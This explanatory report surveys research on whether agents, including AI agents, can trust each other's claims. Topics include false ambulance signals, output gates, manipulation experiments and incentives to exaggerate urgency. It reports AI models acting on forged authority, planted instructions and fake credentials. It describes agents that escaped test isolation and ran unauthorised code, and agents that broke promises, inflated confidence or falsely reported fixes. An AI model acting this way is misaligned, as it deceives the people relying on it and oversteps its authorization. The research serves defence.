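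The junction should therefore act even on flagged claims, and someone should investigate them afterwards. The flags still help an investigator find false claims. Checking the 484 flagged claims would uncover 190 false ones, compared with about 10 among 484 claims chosen at random. The other 294 flagged claims would come from honest crews, so a flag alone should never lead to a penalty.

Always yielding, even to flagged claims, could attract more liars once they noticed that a flag didn't stop them. With this detector, refusing flagged claims would become the better choice if more than about 39% of all claims were false. If only 2% were false, refusal would be justified with a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than about one true claim in 1,000. Some evidence may already be that reliable, such as a clear camera view showing no vehicle where the ambulance claims to be.

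The same rule gives a different answer for payments. Suppose that paying a false refund costs $120, while delaying a true one by a few minutes costs $1. The payments agent should pay immediately only if the probability that the claim is true is at least 120/121, or about 99.2%. With the same detector and base rate, an unflagged claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, so the agent should pay it immediately. If a claim is flagged, the agent should ask the approver before paying.

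### Field data that would settle it

A city could first run a detector at its junctions without letting it affect the lights. For each emergency claim, researchers would check the detector's result against the dispatcher's log, which shows whether the ambulance was really on a call. If the detector flagged none of 3,000 genuine journeys, they could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000. The journeys would have to include night driving, heavy traffic and ambulances on the wrong side of the road.

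They would also need to check a random sample of unflagged claims, because lies the detector missed would otherwise never appear in the results. The sample would have to be large, since only about one unflagged claim in 1,000 is false in the example above. Real attacks may be too rare to measure the detection rate, so a team could stage them on a closed road with a genuine ambulance radio. It could also send false reports of pedestrians, and use dummies as the pedestrians in true reports. The team could then replace the assumed ratio of 20 to 1 with one based on records of how long ambulances wait when traffic doesn't yield and how often needless yielding causes a crash.

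For software agents, an outside team could write new lies to test a fixed version of PCM and run the competing protocols' actual software. A company could also compare its agents' claims with its accounts a month later, when it knows which payments the named approvers disputed. That would show how common false claims are in ordinary work, which PCM-Lies can't show because its author chose the mix of true and false claims.

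## Can a language model judge another agent's claim?

A payments agent that runs on a language model can read a request and consider whether the story makes sense, much as a human clerk would. Designers disagree about how much should depend on the model's assessment. Some want the receiving model to weigh every message it gets, while others would let it propose a refund but leave the decision to ordinary software, which can't be persuaded.

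### The case for each side

Agents write most messages in ordinary language, and few come with a record that software could check. PCM, for example, recognises only four types of claim. A model can read any claim and compare it with the rest of the conversation, so it might notice that a refund request describes goods that were never in order 81. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that teams of agents are easy to attack because each agent treats all incoming messages alike, without the scepticism people would apply. They propose scoring each message for trustworthiness before the receiving agent uses it.

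The argument for outside software is that a liar's message goes into the same model that makes the decision, so a persuasive message can change the decision. A signature doesn't help because, as Ghosh points out, the liar can sign too. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agent Network*, argue that techniques for making individual agents behave well cannot prevent failures that arise when many agents work together. They want designers to build trust into how agents coordinate, and to do so from the start. Their argument is conceptual, but several recent experiments bear on it.

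### The same message in two worlds

Zhu and colleagues ran the paired tasks described at the start. The agent sees identical messages in both versions of a task, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. In each version, the agent could request the protected action (such as a payment), take a safer step (such as asking for confirmation), or do nothing.

One experiment compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated agent authorized to pass them on. When the claim was false, the authenticated, authorized source raised the share of cases in which the model chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 to 38 points for Nemotron 3 Super. The increases were similar when the claim was true, and the difference between true and false claims never exceeded about four points. The models relied more on claims from this source but were no better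 at telling true claims from false ones.

The two versions looked identical, so the result measures reliance, not skill. It also doesn't show that relying on authenticated claims is always a mistake. Zhu and colleagues made half of the authenticated approvals false, but in ordinary work such approvals are probably true more often than unsigned ones.

That experiment combined a verified identity with delegated authority, so it can't show which mattered. A later experiment, with 60 tasks and three models, tested identity cues without authority to approve the action. The table gives the share of cases where each model chose the protected action, first for false claims and then for true ones.

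| Cue attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 50% / 57% | 98% / 95% |
| Authoritative wording | 0% / 0% | 50% / 47% | 98% / 98% |
| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 98% |
| Out-of-date or irrelevant credentials | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 48% |
| Metadata with no bearing on authority | 0% / 0% | 83% / 83% | 95% / 98% |

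Claude never acted on the claims and Llama nearly always did, so a company could get opposite behaviour by switching models. Nemotron did not use evidence sensibly, since a verified identity stopped it from acting at all, even on true claims, and metadata that should have made no difference made it act more often.

The wording of a message mattered too. In another test, Zhu and colleagues sent claims through two arrangements of relaying agents. When the final text stayed the same, switching arrangements barely affected how often GPT-5.4 and Claude acted on false claims. When the relays could rewrite the message, the same switch lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 33 points and Claude's by 17.

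### What a gate outside the model stops

Zhu and colleagues also gave four models false claims with invalid proofs of approval, in 240 cases per model. A gate, the kind of tool-side check described under the fourth view, examined each proof before allowing the action.

| Model | Requested the action | Gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
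| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the gate rejects every invalid proof and the models had no other route to the tool. They still matter to a company choosing a model, because with the gate in place, Llama was as safe against invalid proofs as Claude, although it requested the forbidden action more than half the time. After each of the gate's 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true record, and the model chose a safe next step every time.

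Models noticed some defects. When a proof was visibly out of date, requests on false claims fell by 73 points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude and 33 for Nemotron, but only 3 for Llama. A model can read a date in the text, but it can't tell whether a signature is mathematically valid unless software checks it and reports the result.

The gate still passes a false claim if an attacker controls enough real approvers' keys, because it checks only the proof and has no access to the true record. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with Llama, every false claim got through once the attacker controlled enough approvers to satisfy the rule, and none did before that.

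A cautious model is not a dependable second defence against false claims. In an earlier experiment that required only one signature, Claude requested the action for none of the false claims when the approver was honest, but for 40% of them when the approver was compromised. The compromised approver's valid signature satisfied the gate and also made the claim more convincing to Claude.

### Fake awards and false deadlines

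Several experiments have let liars choose their words, as real liars can. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which shopping agents find restaurants or contractors for their customers and pay the businesses' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained false credentials, such as a Michelin listing, or made-up reviews and claims of many satisfied customers. Others contained planted instructions, including a fake emergency override that warned of an *E. coli* outbreak at one competitor and an FBI investigation into the others.

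Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the emergency override had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all of their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also led the two smaller models to send it extra payments.

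None of the conditions included a genuine award, so a model could do well by ignoring awards. Resisting manipulation also didn't make the models careful buyers. In some markets, Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer it received.

A real case from July 2026 combined false authority with a false deadline. OpenAI models had found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and imposed a six-minute deadline. The reluctant agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

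Lies also work between agents of equal standing. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent instructed to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in about 3% of runs, compared with 70% when it was instructed to deceive. Threats secured the slot in 54% of runs, but 45% ended with no meeting. In the study's other tests, one agent reviewed another's work. Reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually named the threat and said it had no bearing on their decision. False claims swayed reviewers much more than threats did, so an agent that resists threats may still be easy to deceive.

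Models are also poor at recognising impostors by reading their descriptions. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five developers on picking out one genuine Agent Card from among ten close imitations. On average, the models failed about 82% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% failure rate of random guessing. If the genuine publisher had signed its card, software with a list of trusted keys could easily identify it.

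Other experiments found the same pattern that Zhu and colleagues found with authenticated claims. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that a label of authority makes a model more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that the effect varied with the endorser's claimed level of expertise in scientific, legal and medical questions. It also found that steering models away from the bias improved their answers.

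### Do newer models resist better?

A model that ignored everybody would never give in, so a low rate of giving in doesn't prove good judgement. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. The challenges came from simulated users rather than other agents, but they used the same tactics, including claims of expertise and citations the model couldn't look up.

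They scored each model with a measure from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of correct challenges the model accepts and *F* is the share of incorrect ones, the score is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve. A model that can't tell the two apart scores zero. One that accepts 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones scores about 1.7. If it became more stubborn and accepted 50% and 5%, its score would hardly change, because it would have become harder to move but no better at judging. A model that accepts 95% and 80% scores only 0.8.

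The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and they abandoned a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. The older Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Stronger wording made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in, but citations they couldn't check made them more likely to. The newest models did best, although the groups also differ in size and developer.

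Robinson and colleagues found less encouraging results for models released in 2026. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three tasks: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another agent gave advice at each step. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Malicious advice lowered success by an average of 41 percentage points, and honest advice raised it by 20.

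The effect of a malicious adviser varied greatly between tasks, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website task but only 10 on the code task. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but every model did much worse with a malicious adviser.

These results are consistent if newer models resist obvious tricks and unsupported pressure better than older ones, but still follow plausible advice too readily. The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' tests knew the right answer and wrote a new message for each situation, which is a harder challenge than a fixed sentence about a Michelin listing.

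### Models that score what they are told

Robinson and colleagues found that the models could often recognise bad advice when asked about it directly. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and honest ones 0.54. But they often didn't use this judgment when choosing what to do.

The researchers therefore built a harness, software that makes the model judge advice before acting on it. In separate conversations, the model works out what the adviser wants it to do, rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and chooses its own action without seeing the advice. The harness then compares an estimate of how far the adviser can be trusted with an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. It follows the advice if the first is higher and the model's own choice if the second is.

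Trust starts at 0.5. After a first rating of *v*, the paper's formulas for trust reduce to 0.5 + *v*²/4 if the rating is positive and 0.5 − *v*²/4 if it is negative. Suppose the model succeeds alone 70% of the time. A rating of −0.5 lowers trust to 0.44, and a rating of 0.5 raises it only to 0.56. Both are below 0.7, so the harness ignores the adviser in either case. The harness follows a new adviser at once only if the first rating is about 0.9 or higher.

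The harness recovered 36 of the points lost to malicious advice, twice as many as a simple warning in the model's instructions did. But it also lowered performance with an honest adviser by 17 points, as expected from the arithmetic, because it often rejects good advice from an adviser without a track record.

Warnings have a similar drawback. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only for reasons that held up on a second look. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong, and its judgement did not improve.

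### Reading the model's attention

He and colleagues tried using signals inside the model instead of its stated opinion. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier word influences the next step. The researchers built a collection of more than 20,000 messages, most of which broke exactly one of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and writing quality. Different faults produced different patterns of attention. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model for each standard to estimate the chance that a message breaks it.

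In tests of this trust manager, teams of agents solved problems in physics, mathematics, programming and general knowledge while an attacker corrupted messages. The manager caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68%. In runs that had no attack and reached the right answer, the manager still flagged 7% to 10% of messages. One attack makes agents refuse their work, and in one physics test the manager cut its success rate from 95% to 24%.

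The manager also tracks each agent's flags and removes any agent flagged on more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 problems. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker and no honest agents, but those attackers misbehaved constantly. If the manager caught 85% of bad messages and wrongly flagged 8% of good ones, an agent that lied in half of its messages would be flagged on about 47% of its messages and stay in the team. An agent that told a single damaging lie would be far below the limit.

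Of the six standards, the manager was worst at judging factual accuracy. To catch 91% of factual errors, it had to flag 33% of acceptable messages. He et al. therefore sent uncertain cases to another model with web search. That helps with a false statement about physics, but no website shows whether Alice approved a refund. They also discussed attackers who adapt to the manager, but didn't test any such attacks. They argued that outsiders would have no access to the manager's scores, but an attacker could still practise on a copy of a similar open model.

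### Suspicion and knowledge

Training can make a language model better at noticing suspicious messages, but not at knowing whether their claims are true. The model can look for clues such as a contradiction, an expired date, or pressure to act before anyone checks. But if an honest agent and a liar would send exactly the same words, even the most intelligent model can't tell from those words alone whether the claim is true.

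Bayes' rule shows how much a clue is worth:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how often honest senders write this ÷ how often liars do).

In Zhu and colleagues' paired tasks, the ratio in brackets is exactly 1, so reading the message leaves the odds unchanged. If 1 refund claim in 200 is false, the odds that a claim is true are 199 to 1. With the costs assumed earlier, the payments agent should pay immediately if the odds are at least 120 to 1. If the message uses a kind of pressure that is three times as common among liars, the odds fall to about 66 to 1, and the agent should ask the approver first, even though the claim is still very probably true.

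A language model that lies skilfully can easily copy honest messages and push the ratio back towards 1, but it can't change a record it doesn't control. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) looked at ten cases in which agents reported that they had fixed a problem. Of the claims about code, 40% failed a mechanical check of the code. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but someone reading only the reports could not have found the failures. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that signs a receipt for every tool an agent uses and compares the agent's statements with the receipts. This adds less than 15 milliseconds to each response.

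Clear rules about records also help models that are otherwise easy to sway. Basta and colleagues had their seven models act as customer-service agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five, including Llama 3.3, never made the change without that confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 36% of the conversations where an unverified user claimed authority. Software therefore needs to enforce even a simple rule if the model is weak or the stakes are high.

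### A test that would settle the dispute

The paired tasks exclude clues by design, while most of the persuasion experiments contain clues but don't compare the model's judgement with an outside check. A better test would use both true and false claims and tell the sender which are which. The sender would write its own message and earn a reward whenever the receiver acted on it. Some senders would practise against the receiver beforehand, since real attackers could.

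The researchers would give each message to four receivers: a model that sees only the message, a model that can also look up the record, a gate that checks proofs, and a gate combined with a model. For each receiver, they would measure the share of true claims and the share of false claims it acted on, and how long it delayed acting on the true ones. With 1,000 claims of each kind, they could measure the difference between the two shares to within about four percentage points.

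The messages should cover the tactics that have worked elsewhere. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of attacks on teams of agents, includes one that ends a request with a phrase such as "As requested by the admin". *Belief in Authority* (2026) uses 12-turn conversations, which would show whether pressure builds over time.

If a model that sees only the message can still separate true claims from false ones after the senders have practised, it should have a part in the decision. If practice removes its advantage, designers would do better to work on records and gates. The most informative cases would be false claims signed with a stolen key, because the gate would pass all of them. A model that stopped many of these without blocking many genuine approvals would add protection that the gate can't provide.

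## Do AI agents exaggerate when it pays?

The payroll agent in the cluster example may run on a language model whose developer trained it to be honest. If the agent stays honest even when overstating urgency would get its job done sooner, the scheduler can offer an urgency scale with many levels and rely on most of the reports it receives. The agent might stay honest because developers reward accurate answers across a wide range of tasks, and that habit may carry over to reporting urgency.

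The opposing argument is that the model gained nothing by answering falsely in most of that training. Once deployed, the agent acts for a department that wants its jobs done, and the department can reword the agent's instructions or retrain it until the jobs get done. On this view, the scheduler needs coarse scales, charges and audits no matter how well its agents behave in tests.

### The true value plus the bias

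Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. In each of 39,569 calls, they gave a model a true value between 0 and 1, its bias (one of five values from 0 to 0.12) and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message. They told the model to maximise its own payoff in some prompts, stressed honesty in others, and did neither in the rest.

The models reported the true value exactly when they had no bias, and typically reported the true value plus the bias when they had one. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Prompts that stressed honesty made almost no difference.

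In the table, information means the share of uncertainty about the true value that a message removes. The face-value column assumes that every report equals the true value plus the bias.

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Scheduler's loss at face value | Scheduler's loss in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 53% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
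| 0.04 | 91% | 33% | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 85% | 22% | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 82% | 18% | 0.014 | 0.035 |

The models therefore revealed 1.8 times as much as the most informative equilibrium at the smallest bias and 4.5 times as much at the largest. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.)

Suppose payroll's job has an urgency of 0.50 and its agent, with a bias of 0.12, reports 0.62. If the scheduler knows the bias, it subtracts 0.12 and recovers 0.50, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Otherwise, it gives the job a priority of 0.62, as the agent wanted. Even then, the scheduler does better than it would in the equilibrium, because a number that is 0.12 too high is still more informative than one of two broad categories.

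The harm is greater when the scheduler has to rank jobs from agents with different biases. If research's agent has a bias of only 0.01, it reports a job with an urgency of 0.58 as 0.59. The scheduler then runs payroll's job first, although research's is more urgent.

A scheduler could estimate each agent's bias and subtract it if it knew how urgent that agent's jobs are on average. If the payroll agent's jobs have an average urgency of 0.50 and it reports an average of 0.62, its bias is about 0.12. With urgency spread evenly from 0 to 1, 400 reports would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The correction stops working once the agent exaggerates more to offset it. The models in the benchmark could not do this, because each call was separate and the researchers fitted the receiver to the messages afterwards.

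### Models that could be vague but weren't

The models were open partly because they did not try the alternative. In a further test, the researchers told them that the equilibrium divides the range into a given number of intervals, but not where the boundaries fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, the other two reasoning models, did so in 20% to 64%. The four older models without extended reasoning almost never did.

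Some of this may be recall, since the formula for the boundaries is standard and was probably in the training data. The researchers tested this by specifying an impossibly large number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the error and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, and often followed the impossible number.

No model used these equilibrium intervals without the hint, but being vague would not have helped them. The receiver learned to correct for any constant exaggeration, so at a bias of 0.12 a sender that reported openly lost 0.014, while one that used the intervals would have lost 0.050. The benchmark does not show what the same models would do if hiding information helped them.

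### When a small lie wins a place

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a setting where exaggeration did help. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each found material to answer a web query and stated how confident it was that the material was relevant. A coordinator used the contributions of the two most confident agents.

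The researchers kept each agent's material and original confidence fixed and asked the agent to report its confidence again under different rules. When agents benefited from being one of the two selected, they reported confidence that was 0.218 higher on average than after a neutral request to report again. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

Adding a Brier score, the squared-error penalty described earlier, reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The reason is that a cutoff rewards a tiny lie as much as a large one. If an agent believes its material has a 55% chance of being relevant and the cutoff is 0.60, it needs to add only 0.05. The expected penalty for that is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the lie pays if a place is worth more than 0.0025. In general, a lie of size *d* that wins a place worth *B* pays when

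*B* > *ηd*²,

where *η* is the weight of the penalty. Making the penalty ten times heavier would raise the expected cost of this lie to 0.025, but an agent with a belief of 0.59 could still cross for 0.001. However heavy the penalty, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff for lying to pay.

### Charging an agent for the place it takes

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy that removes the prize for crossing. It has four parts:

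1. The platform takes back whatever benefit it gives an agent for being selected.
2. It charges the agent for the value that the other agents would have added in its place, according to their reports.
3. It audits a random sample of contributions, including ones it didn't use, and pays selected agents for material that proves relevant.
4. It adds a Brier score for the audited reports.

If the platform audits 10% of contributions, it multiplies each audited payment by ten so that the average stays the same.

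Suppose there is one place, relevant material is worth 1, and a rival reports 0.60. An agent that believes 0.55 but reports 0.65 wins the place. It pays 0.60 for displacing the rival and expects to earn 0.55 from the audit, so it expects to lose 0.05. With a penalty weight of 1, it also loses 0.01 through the score. Reporting 0.55 would have avoided both losses. An agent that believes 0.70 can report honestly, pay the 0.60, and expect to gain 0.10.

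The researchers then let agents look up the expected payoff of each possible report before choosing one, and compared the full remedy with the Brier score alone and with a simpler rule that has only parts 1 and 4.

| Rule | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries where the selection matched the one from honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit taken back, plus Brier score | 2.1% | 92.5% |
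| Full remedy with audits and displacement charge | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The Brier score was the only rule under which more agents crossed than the 51.6% who crossed without a payoff calculator. This suggests that the calculator helped agents find lies that raised their payoff under the Brier score, and helped them see that lying wouldn't do so under the other two rules.

The full remedy left the fewest agents over the cutoff, but it still changed the selection in 14.5% of queries, nearly twice as many as the simpler rule did. It works better than the simpler rule when the platform misjudges what a place is worth, though neither is reassuring for a platform that can only guess that value. With a 5% error, the selection matched the honest one 46.5% of the time under the full remedy and about 15% under the simpler rule.

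Rare audits also make an agent's income erratic. With six agents and a 10% audit rate, about 53% of rounds (0.9⁶) have no audit. In the web test, the variance of payments at that rate was about 15 times what it would be if the platform audited everything. The guarantee assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, don't collude, and gain nothing from selection that the platform can't take back. If being selected brought an agent's company outside customers, the company would still have a reason to exaggerate.

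The remedy also works only for claims that someone can audit, such as whether a document was relevant to a query. Once the scheduler has run a job ahead of others, no one can check whether it was urgent.

### Broken promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used one-shot games in which models knew every payoff and publicly announced what they would do before acting. On average, frontier models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of the situations where they could. In games with two possible actions, the rate was above 70% when breaking the promise benefited the agent. The models' written reasoning mostly didn't mention that they were breaking a promise, so the behaviour looks more like pursuing the payoff without reflection than deliberately planning to deceive.

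Agents kept their word far more often in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), where they played repeated rounds. Agents with a benevolent persona never broke a signal that they would cooperate, those with a neutral persona broke 1.1% of these signals, and those with a deceptive persona broke 84%. Deception didn't serve the deceivers well, because trust eroded and both players ended up refusing to cooperate. Repetition may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since an agent that breaks a promise in a one-shot game never meets the other player again. The studies also used different games, and the first study counted only situations that offered a chance to deviate.

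Repeated play doesn't guarantee honesty, though. In a resource game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of declared intentions were false even when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were false when they had permission. Most of the false declarations were threats the agent didn't carry out, or announcements of one target followed by an attack on another. Some may have been changes of mind rather than lies. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes how to tell the difference by having each agent plan privately before it makes a promise.

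Messages can also be useful without being truthful. When Lorè and colleagues let four small models exchange one-sentence messages in repeated games, the agents switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8%. They also settled more often on the action that was best for both. An earlier study by Lore and Heydari also found steadier play, but neither study measured whether the messages were true. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit across four larger models. Messages changed how much agents cooperated in most games, but whether cooperation rose or fell depended on the model, and pairs of agents with "selfish" personas tended to cooperate less.

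### Agents that learn from reward

The language models in the benchmark hadn't trained in the game they were playing. Several economists and computer scientists have studied much simpler programs that start with no language and learn only from payoffs.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two such programs play the Crawford–Sobel game up to ten million times. The sender saw one of six values and chose one of six messages, which had no meaning at first. The receiver saw the message and chose an action. Each program kept a running estimate of the payoff from each choice and gradually stopped experimenting. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of 101 levels of bias.

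The programs usually reached an equilibrium. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, and carried almost no information once the bias passed about 0.3. Above that level, babbling is the only equilibrium in this six-value version. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Learning from reward therefore led them to behave roughly as the theory predicts, without the extra openness of the language models.

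*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) changed the receiver so that it always knew the sender's current habits and responded to them perfectly. With this change, and with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender never settled into a stable pattern. It sent the same message for all high values. Below them, a sender with a value of 0.30 learned to use the message for a slightly higher value, the receiver adjusted its interpretation, and the sender moved up again. Eventually almost no senders used the lowest message, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with a middling action. Senders with middling values then adopted that message, and the upward shift began again.

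Although the exaggeration in these messages kept growing, the sender and receiver both did better than in the best equilibrium, because the receiver adjusted to each change. Calvano and colleagues expect the messages to convey less information if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender. This would apply to a scheduler whose operators update how much it discounts agents' claims once a quarter.

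*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the third study, gives the receiver something to check. In its simulated grid, the receiver collects apples. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves, but may prefer diamonds. The sender decides in advance how often to recommend the receiver's best move instead of its own, so this isn't pure cheap talk. The angle in the table measures how far their interests diverge, from 0° for identical interests to 90° for a sender that cares only about diamonds.

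| Angle | Receiver's score when it sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver's score when it sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| No advice | −20.8 | 11.7 |

The advice helped the receiver less as its interests and the sender's diverged, and the decline was much steeper when the receiver could see little for itself. A receiver that could see more could ignore bad advice, so the sender had to give more useful advice to influence it. Checking claims against independent evidence can therefore improve what senders choose to report, as well as catch false reports.

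In two of the three studies, learned messages clearly became less useful to the receiver as its interests diverged from the sender's. In the third, the sender exaggerated constantly, but a fast receiver could still extract most of the information. None of the studies used language models.

### Why the results differ

In both the benchmark and the confidence study, models raised their reports when the payoff rule favoured higher ones, although the two seem to disagree about whether models are honest. The raised reports differed in how much information they preserved. If an agent adds 0.12 to every report, its jobs stay in the same order and a receiver can subtract the 0.12. At a cutoff, an agent that believes 0.40 and one that believes 0.60 may both report 0.80, and the receiver can't recover the difference.

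Calling the benchmark's models dishonest may also be too harsh. They sent only numbers, and a model's 0.62 may have been a request for that priority rather than a claim about urgency. A scheduler that reads the number as urgency is misled either way.

Senders became more deceptive when their instructions encouraged or allowed deception. A deceptive persona raised broken promises from about 1% to 84%, and permission to lie increased false declarations by about half. Telling the benchmark's models to maximise their payoff changed little, perhaps because they were already adding the whole bias. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents deceived at a rate above 84% by default, and that explicit permission made their messages more deceptive without helping them win.

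The effect of larger stakes is less clear, because the models played for points or simulated rewards. Learning from reward could matter more than any instruction. If a company rewards an agent in training for how quickly its jobs finish, the agent has the same reason to inflate its messages as the simple programs did, whatever its developer taught it about honesty. This is an inference from small simulations, but it is a good reason not to rely on tests of the model as its developer released it.

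The rules for using agents' reports can also be designed so that agents gain nothing by lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report their preferences to systems that assign partners. The agents mostly told the truth under rules that make honesty the best strategy. Under a rule that rewards misreporting, some agents worked out how to exploit it, and under a more complicated one they tried to but often ended up worse off. This is a reason to design incentives well even if today's models are fairly honest, since a good rule does little to disadvantage an honest agent.

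### No test yet with urgent jobs

None of these experiments has an agent report how urgent its own job is while other agents' jobs wait. The nearest evidence comes from a simulated market in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), where an agent low on stock depends on others to resupply it. The odds that such an agent's message was misleading or otherwise misaligned were 1.58 times as high as for better-stocked agents. When other language models judged the messages, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.4. It dropped to 1.10 when three judges' verdicts were combined, so the effect may be small or absent. The low-stock agents may also have been careless under pressure rather than lying to get supplies.

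A direct test could give each agent a series of jobs whose true urgency is known to the researchers but not to the scheduler. In one version, a job's priority would rise smoothly with its reported urgency. In another, only jobs with reported urgency above a cutoff would run at once. The researchers would vary how much an early finish is worth and whether they tell the agent to describe the job accurately or to get it done first. Some agents would start fresh each time, while others would train on the results of several thousand earlier jobs.

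The test should also include plain emergency claims, such as "there is a patient on board", because a model that is willing to add 0.1 to an urgency score may refuse to invent a patient. With 1,000 routine jobs in each condition, the researchers could estimate to within about three percentage points the share that agents falsely call emergencies. They would also need to include real emergencies to see how long those wait once the scheduler starts discounting agents' reports.

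## Can liars be held to account without tracking everyone?

A junction that detects a vehicle falsely claiming to be an ambulance can refuse that vehicle's next request only if it can recognise the sender. Fines, reputations and certificate withdrawal also depend on recognising the sender. But any method of recognising a liar later could also be used to recognise every honest driver who passes.

The case for accountability is that V2X works only if most drivers leave it switched on. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) cites a risk assessment that found the main danger was drivers turning off their radios after too many false warnings. If nobody can remove the senders of those warnings, honest drivers lose the benefit too.

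A car may broadcast its position ten times a second to anyone with a receiver, and most private cars have one registered owner. If each message carried a permanent identifier, a stranger could work out where that owner lives, works and sees a doctor. The case for privacy is that this would expose every honest driver to tracking so that the authorities could find a few liars.

Brecht and colleagues designed the US Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which lets authorities exclude a misbehaving radio unit while preventing any one organisation from tracking a car.

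### Twenty names a week

In the SCMS design, a car receives at least 20 pseudonym certificates for each week, all valid for that whole week, and stores one to three years' worth. It might switch certificates every five minutes, so someone who records its messages in two places far apart will usually see two certificates with nothing in common.

This protection is partial. A car driven for an hour a day would switch certificates about 84 times a week, so it would use each of its 20 about four times. An eavesdropper could link messages that share a certificate, but only within that week. Anyone with receivers along the whole route could follow the car by its path, whatever certificates it used.

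The bodies that issue the certificates could also spy on drivers, so the design divides the work among them:

| Body | What it knows | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
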